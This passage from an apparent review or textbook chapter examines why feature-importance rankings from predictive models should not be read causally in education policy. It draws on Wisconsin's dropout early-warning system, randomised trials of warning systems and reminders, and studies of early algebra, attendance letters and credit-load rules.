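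Researchers often treat explanations of a model as evidence about the world. *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* reviewed 181 papers, mostly in business research, that used SHAP or LIME, and found that 42.5% did this. In leading journals the figure was 16.1%. The paper recommends using explanations to propose hypotheses and other methods to test them. It cites a study of restaurant survival that used SHAP to pick out promising features and then estimated their effects with a causal method. Liu and Yu propose a similar approach for public policy. The remaining disagreement is whether a school may act on a promising feature before anyone has tested it.

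### The objection that causal methods rest on assumptions too

Supporters of feature rankings can reply that causal methods have the same weakness. Double machine learning assumes that the analyst has recorded every confounder, and no one can confirm this from the data. In the homework example, the records would look the same if there were no hidden preparation and each point of homework added 0.6 to the exam score. In *Statistical causal inference methods for observational research in PER*, a primer for physics education researchers, Adlakha and Kuo agree that results from observational studies cannot support one causal model over its rivals.

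The objection is correct, so an adjusted estimate should not be treated as proof. The discount example shows that such an estimate can be as wrong as the predictive model. But reading the predictive model causally requires more assumptions. An adjusted estimate for homework assumes that no unrecorded factor confounds homework. Reading a whole ranking as a list of effects requires the same assumption for every feature on it, and also that the features do not confound, mediate or stand in for one another. Dillon and colleagues argue that all causal conclusions need assumptions, but that those needed to read an ordinary predictive model causally are often unrealistic.

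Stating an assumption also lets people argue about how much bias would result if it were wrong. In a linear model like the homework example, the bias equals the confounder's effect on the outcome multiplied by the average difference in the confounder between students one point apart on the feature. Here the bias is 1 × 0.5 = 0.5. For hidden preparation to explain the whole slope of 0.6, the product would have to be 0.6. A teacher who knows the course may be able to judge whether that is plausible.

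The objection counts more against the strictest form of the causal view. If an untestable assumption were enough to disqualify evidence, schools could act only on randomised experiments. *Embedding Experiments*, a guide to running trials inside real courses, calls experiments combined with analysis of existing data the most compelling test of a causal claim. But experiments can be slow and expensive, and applying the results of even a good one means assuming that next year's students will respond as this year's did. A more workable standard would require someone to state the causal assumption behind a change and give reasons to believe it. Chicago's on-track indicator partly meets that standard, since the district's rules tied course credits to graduation, though not to learning.

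Adlakha and Kuo suggest using observational studies to propose interventions and predict their results, so that later trials can check the predictions. Suppose the course team ran a pilot that raised homework scores by two points. The predictive model's slope implies that exam scores would rise by 1.2 points, and the estimate adjusted for preparation implies 0.2. With enough students in the pilot, the exam results would show which prediction was closer.

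## The case for using predictions to direct help instead of explaining outcomes

A course team that wants to change the homework needs to know what effect homework has. A school with twenty places in an existing tutoring programme only needs to decide who gets them. Some economists and computer scientists argue that predictive models suit the second decision far better than the first. A confounded feature does little harm if nobody tries to change it. Absences may only be a sign of trouble at home, but they can still help a counsellor find a student who needs support.

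### Decisions that need a forecast

*Prediction Policy Problems* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2015) illustrates the distinction with two decisions about rain. An official facing a drought must decide whether to pay for a rain dance, and so needs to know whether dancing causes rain. Another official sees clouds and must decide whether to carry an umbrella, which only requires knowing how likely rain is.

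They write the payoff from a decision as π(X₀, Y), where X₀ is the action and Y is the outcome. The value of doing slightly more of the action has two parts:

$$\frac{d\pi(X_0,Y)}{dX_0} = \underbrace{\frac{\partial \pi}{\partial X_0}(Y)}_{\text{prediction}} + \underbrace{\frac{\partial \pi}{\partial Y}\,\frac{\partial Y}{\partial X_0}}_{\text{causation}}$$

The prediction term is the direct value of the action, which depends on what Y turns out to be. The causation term is the value of a change in Y multiplied by how much the action changes Y. An umbrella does not affect the weather, so its causation term is zero. A rain dance is worth nothing unless it brings rain, so its prediction term is zero. A model with biased coefficients can still be used for an umbrella decision if its predictions are good.

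One example is hip and knee replacement among older Americans. Recovery is painful and takes months, so the operation makes sense only for patients who live long enough to benefit. About 4% of patients died between one and twelve months after surgery, but among the tenth with the highest predicted risk, 24% did. The researchers simulated giving the highest-risk group's operations to eligible patients at ordinary risk instead. This would avoid 10,512 futile operations a year and redirect $158 million, but it would also postpone surgery for 38,533 high-risk patients who would have survived the year.

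Kleinberg and colleagues also describe identifying the highest-risk young people for an intervention as a prediction problem. Ludwig later organised a conference session for policy analysts, APPAM's *Super Session* (2019), and its programme describes the question of which students will drop out as a prediction problem too.

The umbrella analogy fits dropout less well than it fits hip surgery. A new hip helps any patient who lives long enough to walk on it, and the decision to operate takes life expectancy as given. Tutoring is useful mainly because it might change whether a student graduates, so its value depends on its causal effect on the outcome being predicted. A school can therefore rank students by risk alone only if it assumes that help works about equally well for everyone at real risk. Kleinberg and colleagues checked whether the benefit of surgery might also vary with risk, and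 found that signs of need, such as doctor visits for joint pain, did not vary significantly with the predicted risk of death. Schools that rank students by risk rarely have a comparable check.

### Wisconsin's Dropout Early Warning System

Wisconsin applied this approach statewide. According to The Markup's *Takeaways from Our Investigation into Wisconsin's Racially Inequitable Dropout Algorithm*, the state's Department of Public Instruction first asked for $20 million in 2011 to send to struggling districts. The governor refused the request and cut state funding for schools by nearly $800 million. The department then turned to prediction and began piloting the Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS) in 2012.

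*Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) evaluates almost a decade of DEWS use. The system used more than 40 features, including test scores, attendance, suspensions, family income, race, gender and statistics about a student's school. Every year the department trained new models on the five most recent cohorts with known graduation results.

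Each middle school student received a score from 0 to 100, the estimated chance of graduating from high school on time. The margin of error was usually about 3 points. A student was labelled "high risk" if the score plus the margin was below 78.5, "low risk" if the score minus the margin was above 78.5, and "moderate risk" otherwise. About 11% of students received the high-risk label each year. High school counsellors used the labels mainly to decide which incoming students to look at first.

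Staff also saw separate ratings for attendance, behaviour, mobility and test results. The Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction's *WISEdash for Districts Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS) Dashboards* calls these "malleable domains". Most of the ratings came from fixed rules. For example, a student who had missed more than 20 days of school was rated high risk for attendance. The department described the score as a starting point for inquiry and told schools to combine it with local knowledge.

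DEWS worked as a forecast. Among about 215,000 students in four cohorts, nearly 97% of those rated low risk graduated on time, compared with 83% of those rated moderate risk and just under 70% of those rated high risk. The scores were too low overall, but students with higher scores graduated more often, and a counsellor working down a list mainly needs the students to be in the right order.

### Whether the high-risk label helped students

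The better test of a warning is whether students who receive it do better than they otherwise would have. Comparing graduation rates across the labels cannot show this, because the high-risk students were already struggling more. Perdomo and colleagues instead used a **regression discontinuity design**, which compares students just either side of the cut-off. A student whose score plus margin came to 78.4 received the high-risk label, while a nearly identical student at 78.6 received the moderate-risk one. If the high-risk label brought effective help, graduation rates should be higher just below the cut-off than just above it.

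The researchers took the 1,888 students within one point of the cut-off, fitted a line to the graduation results on each side, and measured the gap between the two lines at the cut-off. They also checked that scores did not bunch on one side and that the students on each side had similar attendance, income and demographics.

The high-risk label raised the chance of graduating on time by an estimated 4.8 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −2 to 11.6. An effect of that size would be valuable, since it is roughly the difference between a Wisconsin school at the 35th percentile for graduation and one at the 85th. But the data are consistent with no effect or a slightly harmful one. When the researchers doubled the width of the window, which brought in more students, the estimate fell to 2.4 points and the interval still included zero.

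The Markup, which saw the findings before publication, reported that DEWS had no effect on the graduation of students it labelled high risk, which is a stronger claim than the evidence supports. The design also measures only the difference between two labels for students near one cut-off, so it could miss a benefit to a student with a score of 40. A second test for effects elsewhere checked whether adding past DEWS outputs to a model with the students' other features improved its predictions of graduation. They did not, but this test works only if the yearly changes in the DEWS models were close to random.

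### Race, false alarms and the system's withdrawal

The Markup found that DEWS was wrong nearly three-quarters of the time when it predicted that a student would not graduate on time. Perdomo and colleagues' figures imply roughly the same error rate, since most high-risk students graduated. High-risk students still missed on-time graduation about ten times as often as low-risk students did. Some of the false alarms may be successes, because a student who is flagged, helped and then graduates counts as an error.

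False alarms matter more when the label itself harms students. Middle schools in Racine once used DEWS to choose students for a programme that included sending disruptive children to a separate classroom. In The Markup's *We're Not Living a Predicted Life* (2023), Maurice Newton, a Black student at a Wisconsin high school, said that the words "high risk" target students of colour and do nothing to motivate them. His classmate Mia Townsend thought the state should use the predictions to improve schools in higher-risk areas instead of labelling children.

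The Markup also reported that the predictions were wrong more often for Black and Hispanic students than for White students. Perdomo and colleagues found a different disparity that could hurt students of colour. Among students with an 80% graduation rate, White students scored about 35 and non-White students about 60. A school that helped the lowest scorers first would reach the White students sooner, although both groups were at equal risk. The two findings are compatible because a system that flags a much larger share of Black students will also flag more of the Black students who go on to graduate, even if a given score understates Black students' risk relative to that of White students.

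Many staff did not understand the data they were given. The department's guide to DEWS did not mention that race, gender and eligibility for subsidised lunches were inputs. "They just handed us the data and said, 'Figure it out,'" one superintendent told The Markup. Login records show that about two-thirds of districts opened the system at least once a year, but only 38% of the 80 districts that answered The Markup's survey said they used the predictions.

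A spokesperson for the department replied that DEWS was "math that reflects our systems" and that the state needed such tools because its education system was racist. But in October 2023, the Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction (2023) told districts that it was pausing DEWS and withdrawing the data while it explored other tools. Its website still says the system's future is under evaluation. The department has since announced in *New, certified student data available on DPI's WISEdash Public Portal* that the state's on-time graduation rate reached a record 92%. Withdrawing DEWS did not lead to an obvious decline in graduation, though this does not show that DEWS was useless, because many other things affect graduation.

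García Mathewson explains in *Dropout Risk System Under Scrutiny After The Markup Report* that American law lets governments use race to treat people differently only in a way narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. Preventing dropout could be such an interest, but a state would struggle to defend using race in a system that may not prevent it. A lawyer at the American Civil Liberties Union suggested using data about groups of students wherever that would serve the purpose.

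### Directing help to schools

Perdomo and colleagues compared a model trained on all the features with one trained only on features of schools and districts, such as a cohort's average mathematics score, the median income in the district and spending per pupil. They looked at the 11% of students whom each model rated most at risk, the same share that DEWS had labelled high risk. Of the students chosen using all the features, 61% graduated on time, compared with 68% of those chosen using school and district features alone.

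School features predict so well because Wisconsin's districts are heavily segregated by income and race. Students at the same school tend to resemble one another, so once a model includes school features, a student's own record adds little to the prediction. Five high schools out of more than 500 account for a tenth of the state's dropouts.

The researchers argue that the difference between 61% and 68% does not matter for deciding where to send help. Suppose that help raises any struggling student's chance of graduating by 5 percentage points. Wisconsin has about 65,000 students in each grade, and 11% of them is about 7,150 students. Helping those students would produce about 360 additional graduates, whichever model was used to select them.

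This conclusion depends on the help adding the same number of points for everyone. Suppose instead that it enables one in eight of the students who would otherwise not graduate on time to do so. The group chosen with all the features contains about 2,790 such students and the other group about 2,290, so helping them would produce roughly 350 and 285 additional on-time graduates, respectively. Perdomo and colleagues show that their argument holds for both small and large effects, but they have to assume how the effect varies from student to student. They note that every early warning system that ranks students mainly by risk relies on a similar assumption.

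Targeting schools also misses struggling students in successful districts. About 10% of the students in the test data were outside the school-based high-risk group, even though the full model gave them less than a 90% chance of graduating. Perdomo and colleagues reply that these students attend better-resourced schools, where counsellors have more time for them. They also warn against applying the result to places with a different social geography, such as New York City.

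If the finding holds, a state could save much of the cost of collecting and modelling individual records, and it would not need to label any child or use any student's race. It could also pay for things that can't be given to a single student, such as smaller classes and better buildings. This is close to what Townsend suggested, and to the grants that Wisconsin's department had asked for before it built DEWS. But more money might not reduce dropout, even if a school's features predict it. Perdomo and colleagues conclude that finding students in need is fairly easy, and that it is harder to find help that reliably changes their outcomes.

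### Randomised trials of early warning systems

DEWS went to every district, so Wisconsin has no untreated schools to compare with. Researchers have run randomised trials of other systems. In *Getting students on track for graduation*, Faria, Sorensen and colleagues (2017) randomly assigned 73 high schools in three Midwestern states to adopt an early warning system in 2014/15 or wait a year. The system used no machine learning. A team of staff checked attendance, suspensions, grades and credits, then assigned help to students and monitored their progress (REL Midwest, *Early Warning Intervention and Monitoring System*).

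The trial covered 37,671 students in their first two years of high school. After one year, the results were:

| Share of students who | Schools with the system | Comparison schools |
|---|---|---|
| Missed at least 10% of school time | 10% | 14% |
| Failed at least one course | 21% | 26% |
| Had a low grade average | 17% | 19% |
| Received a suspension | 9% | 9% |
| Had too few credits to graduate on time | 14% | 14% |

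Only the differences in absence and course failure were statistically significant. These differences are encouraging, especially since nearly all the schools carried out little of the programme. But their cause is unclear, because schools with the system did not review data more often or offer more kinds of help than the others. Absence and course failure predict graduation, as they did in Chicago, but Faria and colleagues caution that nobody yet knows whether reducing them in this way raises graduation rates.

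Mac Iver, Stein and colleagues (2019), in *An Efficacy Study of a Ninth-Grade Early Warning Indicator Intervention*, ran a two-year experiment in 41 schools. In each treatment school, a facilitator gave a staff team data on students who were falling behind, helped the team make a plan and tracked the results. Comparison schools carried on as usual and received $5,000 a year, according to the Institute of Education Sciences, the research arm of the US Department of Education. Perdomo and colleagues describe the study's conclusions as similar to those of the 73-school trial. They summarise that trial as finding a small fall in chronic absence and no other effect, but it also found a fall in course failure.

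*Early warning systems for more effective student counselling in higher education* (Plak, Cornelisz and colleagues, 2022) reports the clearest negative result, from a randomised experiment at a large Dutch university. Counsellors received information about each first-year student's risk. The system identified at-risk students accurately, but counselling with its help neither reduced dropout nor improved grades. The researchers suggest that counsellors may also need feedback they can act on and recommended ways of helping. The experiment did not test whether explanations would have helped, though supporters of explainable models could cite this suggestion in their favour.

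Economists who favour prediction have drawn a more optimistic conclusion from other uses of algorithms. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Algorithms*, Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2024) calculated the social return on algorithms in regulation, criminal justice, medicine and education, and found that each provided a "free lunch", meaning large benefits at no net public cost. They call for more development and careful evaluation, but do not claim that governments should necessarily expand these uses.

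A school that adopts a prediction system is making a policy change and needs to measure its effect. *Bridging prediction and intervention in social systems* (2025) takes this position and recommends comparing the system with the decisions officials would have made without it. Accuracy is a poor substitute for that comparison because acting on an accurate forecast can do harm, as *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* shows in medicine. If doctors withhold treatment from patients with a poor prognosis, those patients do badly and the forecast looks correct. A college could make the same mistake by keeping students with low predicted grades out of demanding courses.

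### Risk and response

Even when the help works, the students at greatest risk may not be the ones who benefit most. *Machine Learning Who to Nudge* (Athey, Keleher and Spiess, 2024) tested this with experiments on more than 53,000 community college students in New York City. American students must renew their application for federal financial aid every year. In 2017 and 2018, the City University of New York and ideas42, a behavioural design organisation, sent randomly selected students texts and emails urging them to renew by a June deadline. In 2017 the messages raised the share who filed on time from 37% to 43%.

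Suppose the university could remind only half of the students. An early warning system would choose those least likely to file on their own. The alternative is to choose those whom the reminder would influence most, which requires an estimate of

$$\tau(x) = E[Y(1) - Y(0) \mid X = x]$$

Here *Y*(1) is whether a student files if reminded, *Y*(0) is whether the same student files if not reminded, and *x* is what the university knows about the student. No one can observe both outcomes for one student. But a lottery decided who got reminders, so the difference in filing rates between reminded and unreminded students with similar records estimates the effect for students like them. Athey and colleagues made these estimates with a causal forest, a method that repeatedly splits students into groups to make the effect differ as much as possible between groups.

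They then used the 2017 data to estimate how many students would have filed under each rule, testing each rule only on students whose results had not been used to create it. The figures below for random selection and the combined model are derived from these estimates.

| Who receives reminders | Share filing on time | Share of the full benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 36.5% | None |
| The half least likely to file | About 38.5% | Less than a third |
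| A random half | About 40% | Half |
| The half with the largest estimated effects | 41.2% | 68% |
| The half chosen by a model combining risk and effect | About 41.7% | About 75% |
| Everyone | About 43% | All |

Texting the students at greatest risk of not filing worked less well than texting students chosen at random. Athey and colleagues think that students who were very unlikely to file were also unlikely to respond to a text message, while those already close to filing needed little prompting. For example, students who had left college during the year responded less than those still enrolled.

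Predicted risk was still useful once the researchers combined it with the experiment. Their best model first predicted each student's chance of filing without a reminder, then assumed that a reminder multiplied everyone's odds of filing by the same factor. If that factor were 1.35, a 5% chance would rise to about 6.6%, a 50% chance to about 57%, and a 90% chance to about 92%. The model therefore ranked students with middling chances first. The university could not have learned this from its old records, since no one in them had received the reminders.

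Reminders are a weak intervention, so the result does not mean that schools should generally neglect their highest-risk students. Intensive tutoring might do most for students who are furthest behind, but testing that would need its own large trial, because estimating how an effect varies takes more data than estimating its average. Athey and colleagues also point out that reminders are cheap and did no apparent harm, so the university could send them to everyone; targeting matters more when help is expensive.

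A college may also have good reasons to prioritize the students least likely to file, if losing financial aid would hurt them most. Athey and colleagues suggest giving more weight to those students' outcomes when choosing whom to help. They add that a college could use the same estimates to identify students the reminders fail to reach and design something better for them.

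## Whether changing an influential feature changes the outcome

Schools can't randomly assign good attendance or skill in mathematics to students the way a university can randomly assign reminders. But schools and governments have several times identified strong predictors of success and tried to give them to more students, and researchers have measured the results. These cases are the best available test of whether changing an influential feature changes the outcome.

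Most of the predictors came from regressions, not machine learning. A regression coefficient is the change in the prediction when one feature rises and the model's other features stay the same, so it is a different measure from a SHAP value or a permutation importance. But using any of them to guide policy raises the same problem. The data come from students who acquired the feature in the usual way, through ability, family, a teacher's recommendation or luck, while the policy gives it to students who would not otherwise have had it. A flexible model can fit curves that a regression misses, but it is still fitted to data from the same students. Regression results may even be more likely to hold up when a policy changes the feature, because researchers often choose control variables to isolate an effect, which someone building an early warning system has no reason to do.

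### Advanced mathematics

In *Answers in the Tool Box* (1999), Clifford Adelman, a researcher at the US Department of Education, studied what distinguished students who completed a bachelor's degree. The strongest predictor from high school was how far they had gone in mathematics. Adelman told Education Week (1999) that finishing a course beyond Algebra 2 more than doubled the odds of a degree, "controlling for everything else". Doubling the odds would raise a 50% chance to 67%, or a 20% chance to 33%.

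The Florida Department of Education included the finding in a series of research summaries for planners and decision makers. The finding fit a movement that began in 1983, when a federal commission called for more demanding high school courses. Milton Goldberg, the commission's executive director, later conceded in Education Week (2003) that "we probably said too little about the quality of the courses".

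Adelman's follow-up, *Toolbox Revisited*, compared the high school classes of 1982 and 1992. In both, taking calculus was associated with about eight times the odds of earning a degree. The lowest math course positively associated with a degree was Algebra 2 for the class of 1982 and the next course up for the class of 1992. If Algebra 2 itself prepared students for college, it is hard to see why the benefit would disappear in ten years. One possible explanation is that more students were taking Algebra 2, so it no longer distinguished the stronger ones.

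Students who take algebra in eighth grade do better in later mathematics, and starting early leaves more time for courses beyond Algebra 2. The share of American eighth-graders taking algebra doubled between 1988 and 2007. In 2008, California's board of education voted to require algebra for all the state's eighth-graders, though the state never carried out the plan. In *The Aftermath of Accelerating Algebra*, Clotfelter, Ladd and Vigdor (2013) argue that the push for early algebra relied partly on unwarranted causal conclusions from correlations.

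They tested those conclusions in North Carolina, where two large districts, Charlotte-Mecklenburg and Guilford County, abruptly moved many more students into early algebra in 2002. In Charlotte-Mecklenburg, the share of middling students who took Algebra 1 by eighth grade rose from 51% to 85%. Among students whose earlier test scores were in the second-lowest fifth, it rose from 18% to 63%. The district abandoned the policy two years later, so students with similar scores took algebra at different ages depending on when they were born.

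Clotfelter and colleagues first ran a correlational analysis, comparing students with similar scores in sixth and seventh grade. Those who took algebra early were 9 percentage points more likely to pass Algebra 1, geometry and Algebra 2 in time for college, which about half of all students did. The researchers then used only the differences in timing that the policy had produced, with eight other districts to account for statewide changes. Students whom the policy moved into early algebra were no more likely to pass geometry or Algebra 2 on time. They also scored 0.37 standard deviations lower on the Algebra 1 test, equivalent to falling from the median to about the 36th percentile.

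These students were, however, 4 percentage points more likely to have passed Algebra 1 by the end of tenth grade, because starting early left them time to repeat it. Among students near the 20th percentile of earlier scores, nearly half of those who took algebra in middle school repeated it, compared with about a fifth of those who waited. In the version of the study published in 2015, Clotfelter and colleagues found no positive average effect in any analysis.

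Clotfelter and colleagues think the results are more likely due to students losing time they needed for earlier topics than to districts running short of good algebra teachers. Charlotte-Mecklenburg's algebra teachers did become less experienced, but the researchers calculate that the influx of novices would lower scores by only about 0.01 standard deviations.

The effect also depended on who took the course. Before the change, 97% of Charlotte-Mecklenburg's top fifth of students took algebra by eighth grade, compared with 3% of the bottom fifth. The old records therefore contained almost no evidence about weak students in early algebra, and the few who took it were presumably unusual. In an analysis of placement changes across all ten districts, early algebra raised the chance of passing geometry for the top fifth of students but lowered it by at least 8 percentage points for the bottom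 three-fifths.

Chicago had made a broader change in 1997, when it ended remedial ninth-grade courses and required all students to take algebra and college-preparatory English. *College Preparatory Curriculum for All* (Allensworth, Nomi and colleagues, 2009) compared successive cohorts of students. More students earned credit in the required courses, but more also failed, test scores did not improve, and students were no more likely to enter college.

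Neither evaluation shows that advanced mathematics is useless. Clotfelter and colleagues studied a change in when students took one course, while earlier teaching stayed the same, and they think better preparation could make early algebra worthwhile. They also cite research by Joshua Goodman, which found that students benefited when states required more mathematics courses for graduation without specifying their level.

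### Early mathematics skill

Children who are good at mathematics when they start school are usually still ahead years later. Duncan and colleagues estimated in 2007, from six datasets, that a child who started one standard deviation ahead would later be 0.42 standard deviations ahead on average. They adjusted for many differences between children and families, so the result seemed a good reason to teach more mathematics in preschool.

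Greg Duncan later helped to test that forecast in *Risky Business* (Bailey, Duncan and colleagues, 2018), which used a trial that randomly assigned 42 schools in Massachusetts and New York either to teach a new preschool mathematics curriculum or to carry on as usual. The paper looked first at only the schools that carried on as usual. After similar adjustments, a child in those schools who was one standard deviation ahead at the end of preschool was still more than 0.40 standard deviations ahead in fifth grade.

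The curriculum raised scores by 0.63 standard deviations at the end of preschool. To compare the later results with the forecast, Bailey and colleagues rescaled them to an initial gain of one standard deviation. On that scale, 0.46 remained after a year, close to the forecast. The figures were 0.08 and −0.02 on two tests in fourth grade, and 0.14 in fifth grade. None of these last three differed significantly from zero, although another analysis of the trial found a significant effect in fifth grade.

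In a large national dataset, early mathematics scores predicted later reading almost as well as they predicted later mathematics. Learning to count may help a little with reading, but it is unlikely to help as much as it does with arithmetic. The early scores probably also reflected lasting influences on all schoolwork, such as general ability or family circumstances, so their predictive power may overstate the effect of teaching early mathematics. A university could run a similar check without an experiment. If quiz marks in a programming course predict results in an unrelated course as well as they predict later programming results, they probably reflect something broader than programming skill.

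Bailey and colleagues also tried a model that allows for such influences:

$$M_t = mM_{t-1} + \lambda P + \text{noise}$$

Here *M* is a child's mathematics skill in year *t*, *P* is everything about the child and their surroundings that affects learning year after year, *λ* is the strength of that influence, and *m* is the share of last year's skill that carries over. If a programme raises skill by one point but leaves *P* unchanged, the gain remaining after *t* years is *m* to the power *t*. The researchers estimated from ordinary records that *m* was about 0.35, so 0.35 of the gain would remain after one year, 0.12 after two and 0.04 after three.

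This model's forecasts fell within the margin of error of every later result in the preschool trial, while the ordinary regression's forecasts did so for only one result in five. A better analysis of the same kind of records can come much closer to an experiment's results. But the model does not identify what *P* contains, so schools cannot use it to find a new feature to change. It also assumes that the programme does not change *P*, which Bailey and colleagues say needs more testing.

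Other programmes show a similar decline. *Timing Matters*, a 2025 review of reading interventions, cites an analysis of many educational programmes in which about 45% of the initial gain in cognitive skills remained after 6 to 12 months, and 18% after one to two years. Early teaching can still be worthwhile despite this decline. Children outside the programme eventually learn to count too, so an advantage in counting disappears even if nobody forgets anything. Some benefits may also appear late. In *Early Montessori education shows delayed benefits for mathematical problem-solving*, a randomised study from 2025, the Montessori pupils had lost an early reading advantage by fifth grade but were better at solving mathematical problems. The researchers had not predicted this and describe the mathematics analysis as exploratory.

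### Attendance

Absence is a strong predictor that schools can try to change directly. In *Reducing Student Absences at Scale by Targeting Parents’ Misbeliefs*, Rogers and Feller ran a trial in Philadelphia with 28,080 households whose children had missed a lot of school. In an earlier survey, parents of such children guessed 9.6 absences on average, when the true figure was 17.8.

The researchers randomly divided the households into four equal groups. One group received only the usual school communications, while the other three received up to five letters during the 2014/15 school year. Some letters gave a general reminder about attendance, some added the child's total absences, and some also compared the child with classmates.

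| Letters | Average days absent | Share missing at least 18 days |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.0 | 36.0% |
| Reminder | 16.4 | 33.0% |
| Reminder and total absences | 16.0 | 32.4% |
| Reminder, total absences and comparison with classmates | 15.9 | 31.9% |

The letters cost about $6 for each extra day of attendance, far less than mentoring programmes. When the letters included the total, siblings in the same household also missed about a day less. The What Works Clearinghouse (2026), a US government service that reviews education research, gave the trial its highest rating for design. In its figures, both excused and unexcused absences fell, so the improvement did not come from schools relabelling absences. Robinson, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Reducing Student Absenteeism in the Early Grades by Targeting Parental Beliefs*, tested a similar approach with younger children in ten districts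 and reduced chronic absence by 15%.

Attendance could therefore be changed, but the trial found no significant effect on test scores. In grades 4 to 8, the estimated effects were −0.001 standard deviations in mathematics and −0.015 in reading. Rogers and Feller had warned in advance that the trial was too small to determine whether the added attendance raised scores. By the time of the tests, the letters had added only 0.6 days of attendance in these grades. If a 180-day year raises scores by about 0.3 standard deviations, 0.6 days would raise them by 0.001, but the trial could not reliably detect an effect smaller than about 0.03.

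By the same arithmetic, the letters would have had to add about 18 days of attendance per student to produce a detectable gain, which is more than the average student in the comparison group missed. The trial cannot show whether better attendance raises achievement, but it shows that the available action can change an important, changeable feature too little to matter. The fall in chronic absence makes the change in attendance look larger than it was, because many students were near the 18-day threshold and one extra day at school was enough to take some below it.

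### Credit load

American colleges treat a student who takes 12 credits a term, usually four courses, as full-time. A bachelor's degree normally requires 120 credits, which takes five years at that pace. Complete College America, a non-profit organisation, urges students to take a fifth course through its 15 to Finish campaign. The organisation's *Stay on Target, Stay on Track* argues that the longer students take, the more likely something in their lives will interrupt their studies.

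The association between credits attempted and earning a degree is substantial. According to the Community College Research Center (2017), new community college students who attempted 15 credits were 9 percentage points more likely to earn a degree than similar students who attempted 12. The center describes the same pattern in Tennessee, citing *Momentum* (Belfield, Jenkins and Lahr, 2016), which was funded through a project led by Complete College America. CIC, an association of independent colleges, advised its members in *Digest No. 01* (2016) to consider making 15 credits the minimum. Tennessee's *Complete to Compete* (2018) proposed that students who completed fewer than 30 credits in a year should risk losing part of their state scholarship.

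Students who take five courses may differ from other students in ways that a regression does not account for, such as working fewer paid hours. Several studies have therefore looked at what happens when something pushes students to take more credits.

The most detailed evidence comes from Maryland, where a rule that took effect in 2018 required students who had held a state grant for two years to complete 30 credits in the previous year to keep the full amount. Students with 24 to 29 credits lost up to a fifth of the grant, and those with fewer than 24 lost all of it. *Baby Carrot and Big Stick* (Lin, 2023) compared changes in grant holders' results with changes among students who received no aid. This isolates the rule's effect if the two groups' results would otherwise have changed by the same amount. *How Does the 15 to Finish Initative Affect Academic Outcomes*, a 2020 doctoral thesis,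 used a similar design to evaluate Indiana's 30-credit rule on two campuses.

Other attempts used prices or support. *Marginal Pricing and Student Investment in Higher Education* (Hemelt and Stange, 2016) compares students at Michigan universities that charged for every credit with similar students at universities where credits above 12 cost little or nothing. *Forging a path to college persistence* (2023) reports a randomised trial in Detroit that added coaching and financial incentives to an existing scholarship.

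| Policy | Effect on credits | Effect on degrees |
|---|---|---|
| Maryland's smaller grant, four-year colleges | 5.1 more earned in four years | 6 points more graduated on time |
| Maryland's smaller grant, community colleges | 3.1 more earned in two years | 3 points more graduated on time |
| Maryland's grant for the poorest, four-year colleges | 3.6 more earned in four years | None found |
| Maryland's grant for the poorest, community colleges | 3.8 more earned in two years | None found |
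| Indiana's rule, Bloomington | Modest increase | None found |
| Indiana's rule, Indianapolis | None found | None found |
| Michigan's free extra credits | 7% of students attempted more, but little change in credits earned | None found, though the estimates are imprecise |
| Detroit's coaching and incentives | More earned | None found after three years |

In Michigan, free credits changed what students signed up for more than what they completed. More students withdrew from a course, and average grades fell. A university that judged the policy by attempted credits, the feature in many of the correlational studies, would have considered it a success.

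Maryland's smaller grant is the clearest case of a change that worked, but the evidence doesn't support the campaign's main advice. Almost all the improvement came from students who had earned fewer than 24 credits in their first year and risked losing the whole grant. Among those at four-year colleges, on-time graduation rose by 7.8 points. Students who had already earned 24 credits could keep more money by reaching 30, but Lin found no significant effect on them. Since 24 credits a year is 12 a term, the change worked by pressing students to complete an ordinary full-time load, not by encouraging them to take a fifth course. Lin followed students for at most four years, so some of the additional on-time graduates might otherwise have finished a year later. The Indiana thesis found no effect on graduation after either four or six years.

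In the rule's first year, 37% of the grant holders it covered lost their whole award. Among the poorest students at community colleges, the share who returned for a third year fell by 6.7 percentage points. In 2025, a bill in the US House of Representatives proposed requiring 30 credits a year for a full Pell Grant, the main federal grant for low-income students. *More Credits, Less Aid* (Bitar, 2025) warned that this would reduce aid for more than a million people. Complete College America's *Statement on Proposed Credit Requirements for Federal Pell Grant Eligibility* (2025) described 15 to Finish as an advising strategy and repeated the claim that it raises on-time graduation.

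A conference paper from April 2026, *Academic Momentum, Financial Aid Dynamics, and Stop-Out Risk*, appears more favourable. It reports that the campaign increased the share of students taking at least 15 credits, and that students with a higher predicted likelihood of doing so were more likely to stay and graduate. But the same characteristics may make a student likely both to take five courses and to graduate, so the second finding could be confounded in the same way as the original association.

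Adding a course may help students more if they start with a lighter load. Burridge, McKinney and colleagues (2024) found that part-time community college students who took one more course were more likely to be enrolled the following year. MDRC, a research organisation, cautions that students with heavy work commitments may not benefit from taking 15 credits a term.

### Where the predictor was a lever

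Early algebra had a better result in California. APPAM's *Heterogeneous Effects of Early Algebra across California Middle Schools* summarises a regression discontinuity study, the method used in Wisconsin to compare students on either side of a cut-off. Taking algebra in eighth grade raised enrolment in advanced mathematics by 30 percentage points in ninth grade, and also raised it in eleventh.

Part of this effect is nearly automatic, because a student who has finished Algebra 1 can move on to the next course. Enrollment also doesn't measure learning. The California estimate applies to students near the cutoff for algebra placement, whereas the North Carolina districts also placed many students in algebra who were well below the usual standard. A school could reasonably use the California result to admit a few more students to algebra, but not to require it of everyone.

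Where changing a feature did change the outcome, the feature had a formal link to it, as Chicago's on-track indicator does. Algebra 1 is a prerequisite for later courses, and a student cannot graduate on time without enough credits. Changing such a feature removes an obstacle that the school or college itself has set, provided that the student can do the work. A high score on a preschool mathematics test, by contrast, partly reflects advantages that a year of extra teaching does not change. A formal link to the outcome is therefore a better reason to act on a feature than a high place in a ranking of influential features.

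Even with such a link, changing the feature may not change the outcome if other obstacles remain. Maryland's poorest students earned more credits under the new rule, but their on-time graduation rate did not rise. Lin suggests that they faced barriers other than credits.

The University of Zambia's course team would face a similar uncertainty if it limited how many courses students could take. In its data, a heavy course load predicted failure, while in the American studies it predicted success. Both associations could be accurate, since American students with heavy loads may have more time and better preparation, and some of the Zambian students may be repeating courses they failed. The team would need to find out why students take so many courses, and whether those affected by a limit would pass more of their courses or only take longer to graduate.

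## How correlated features distort importance scores

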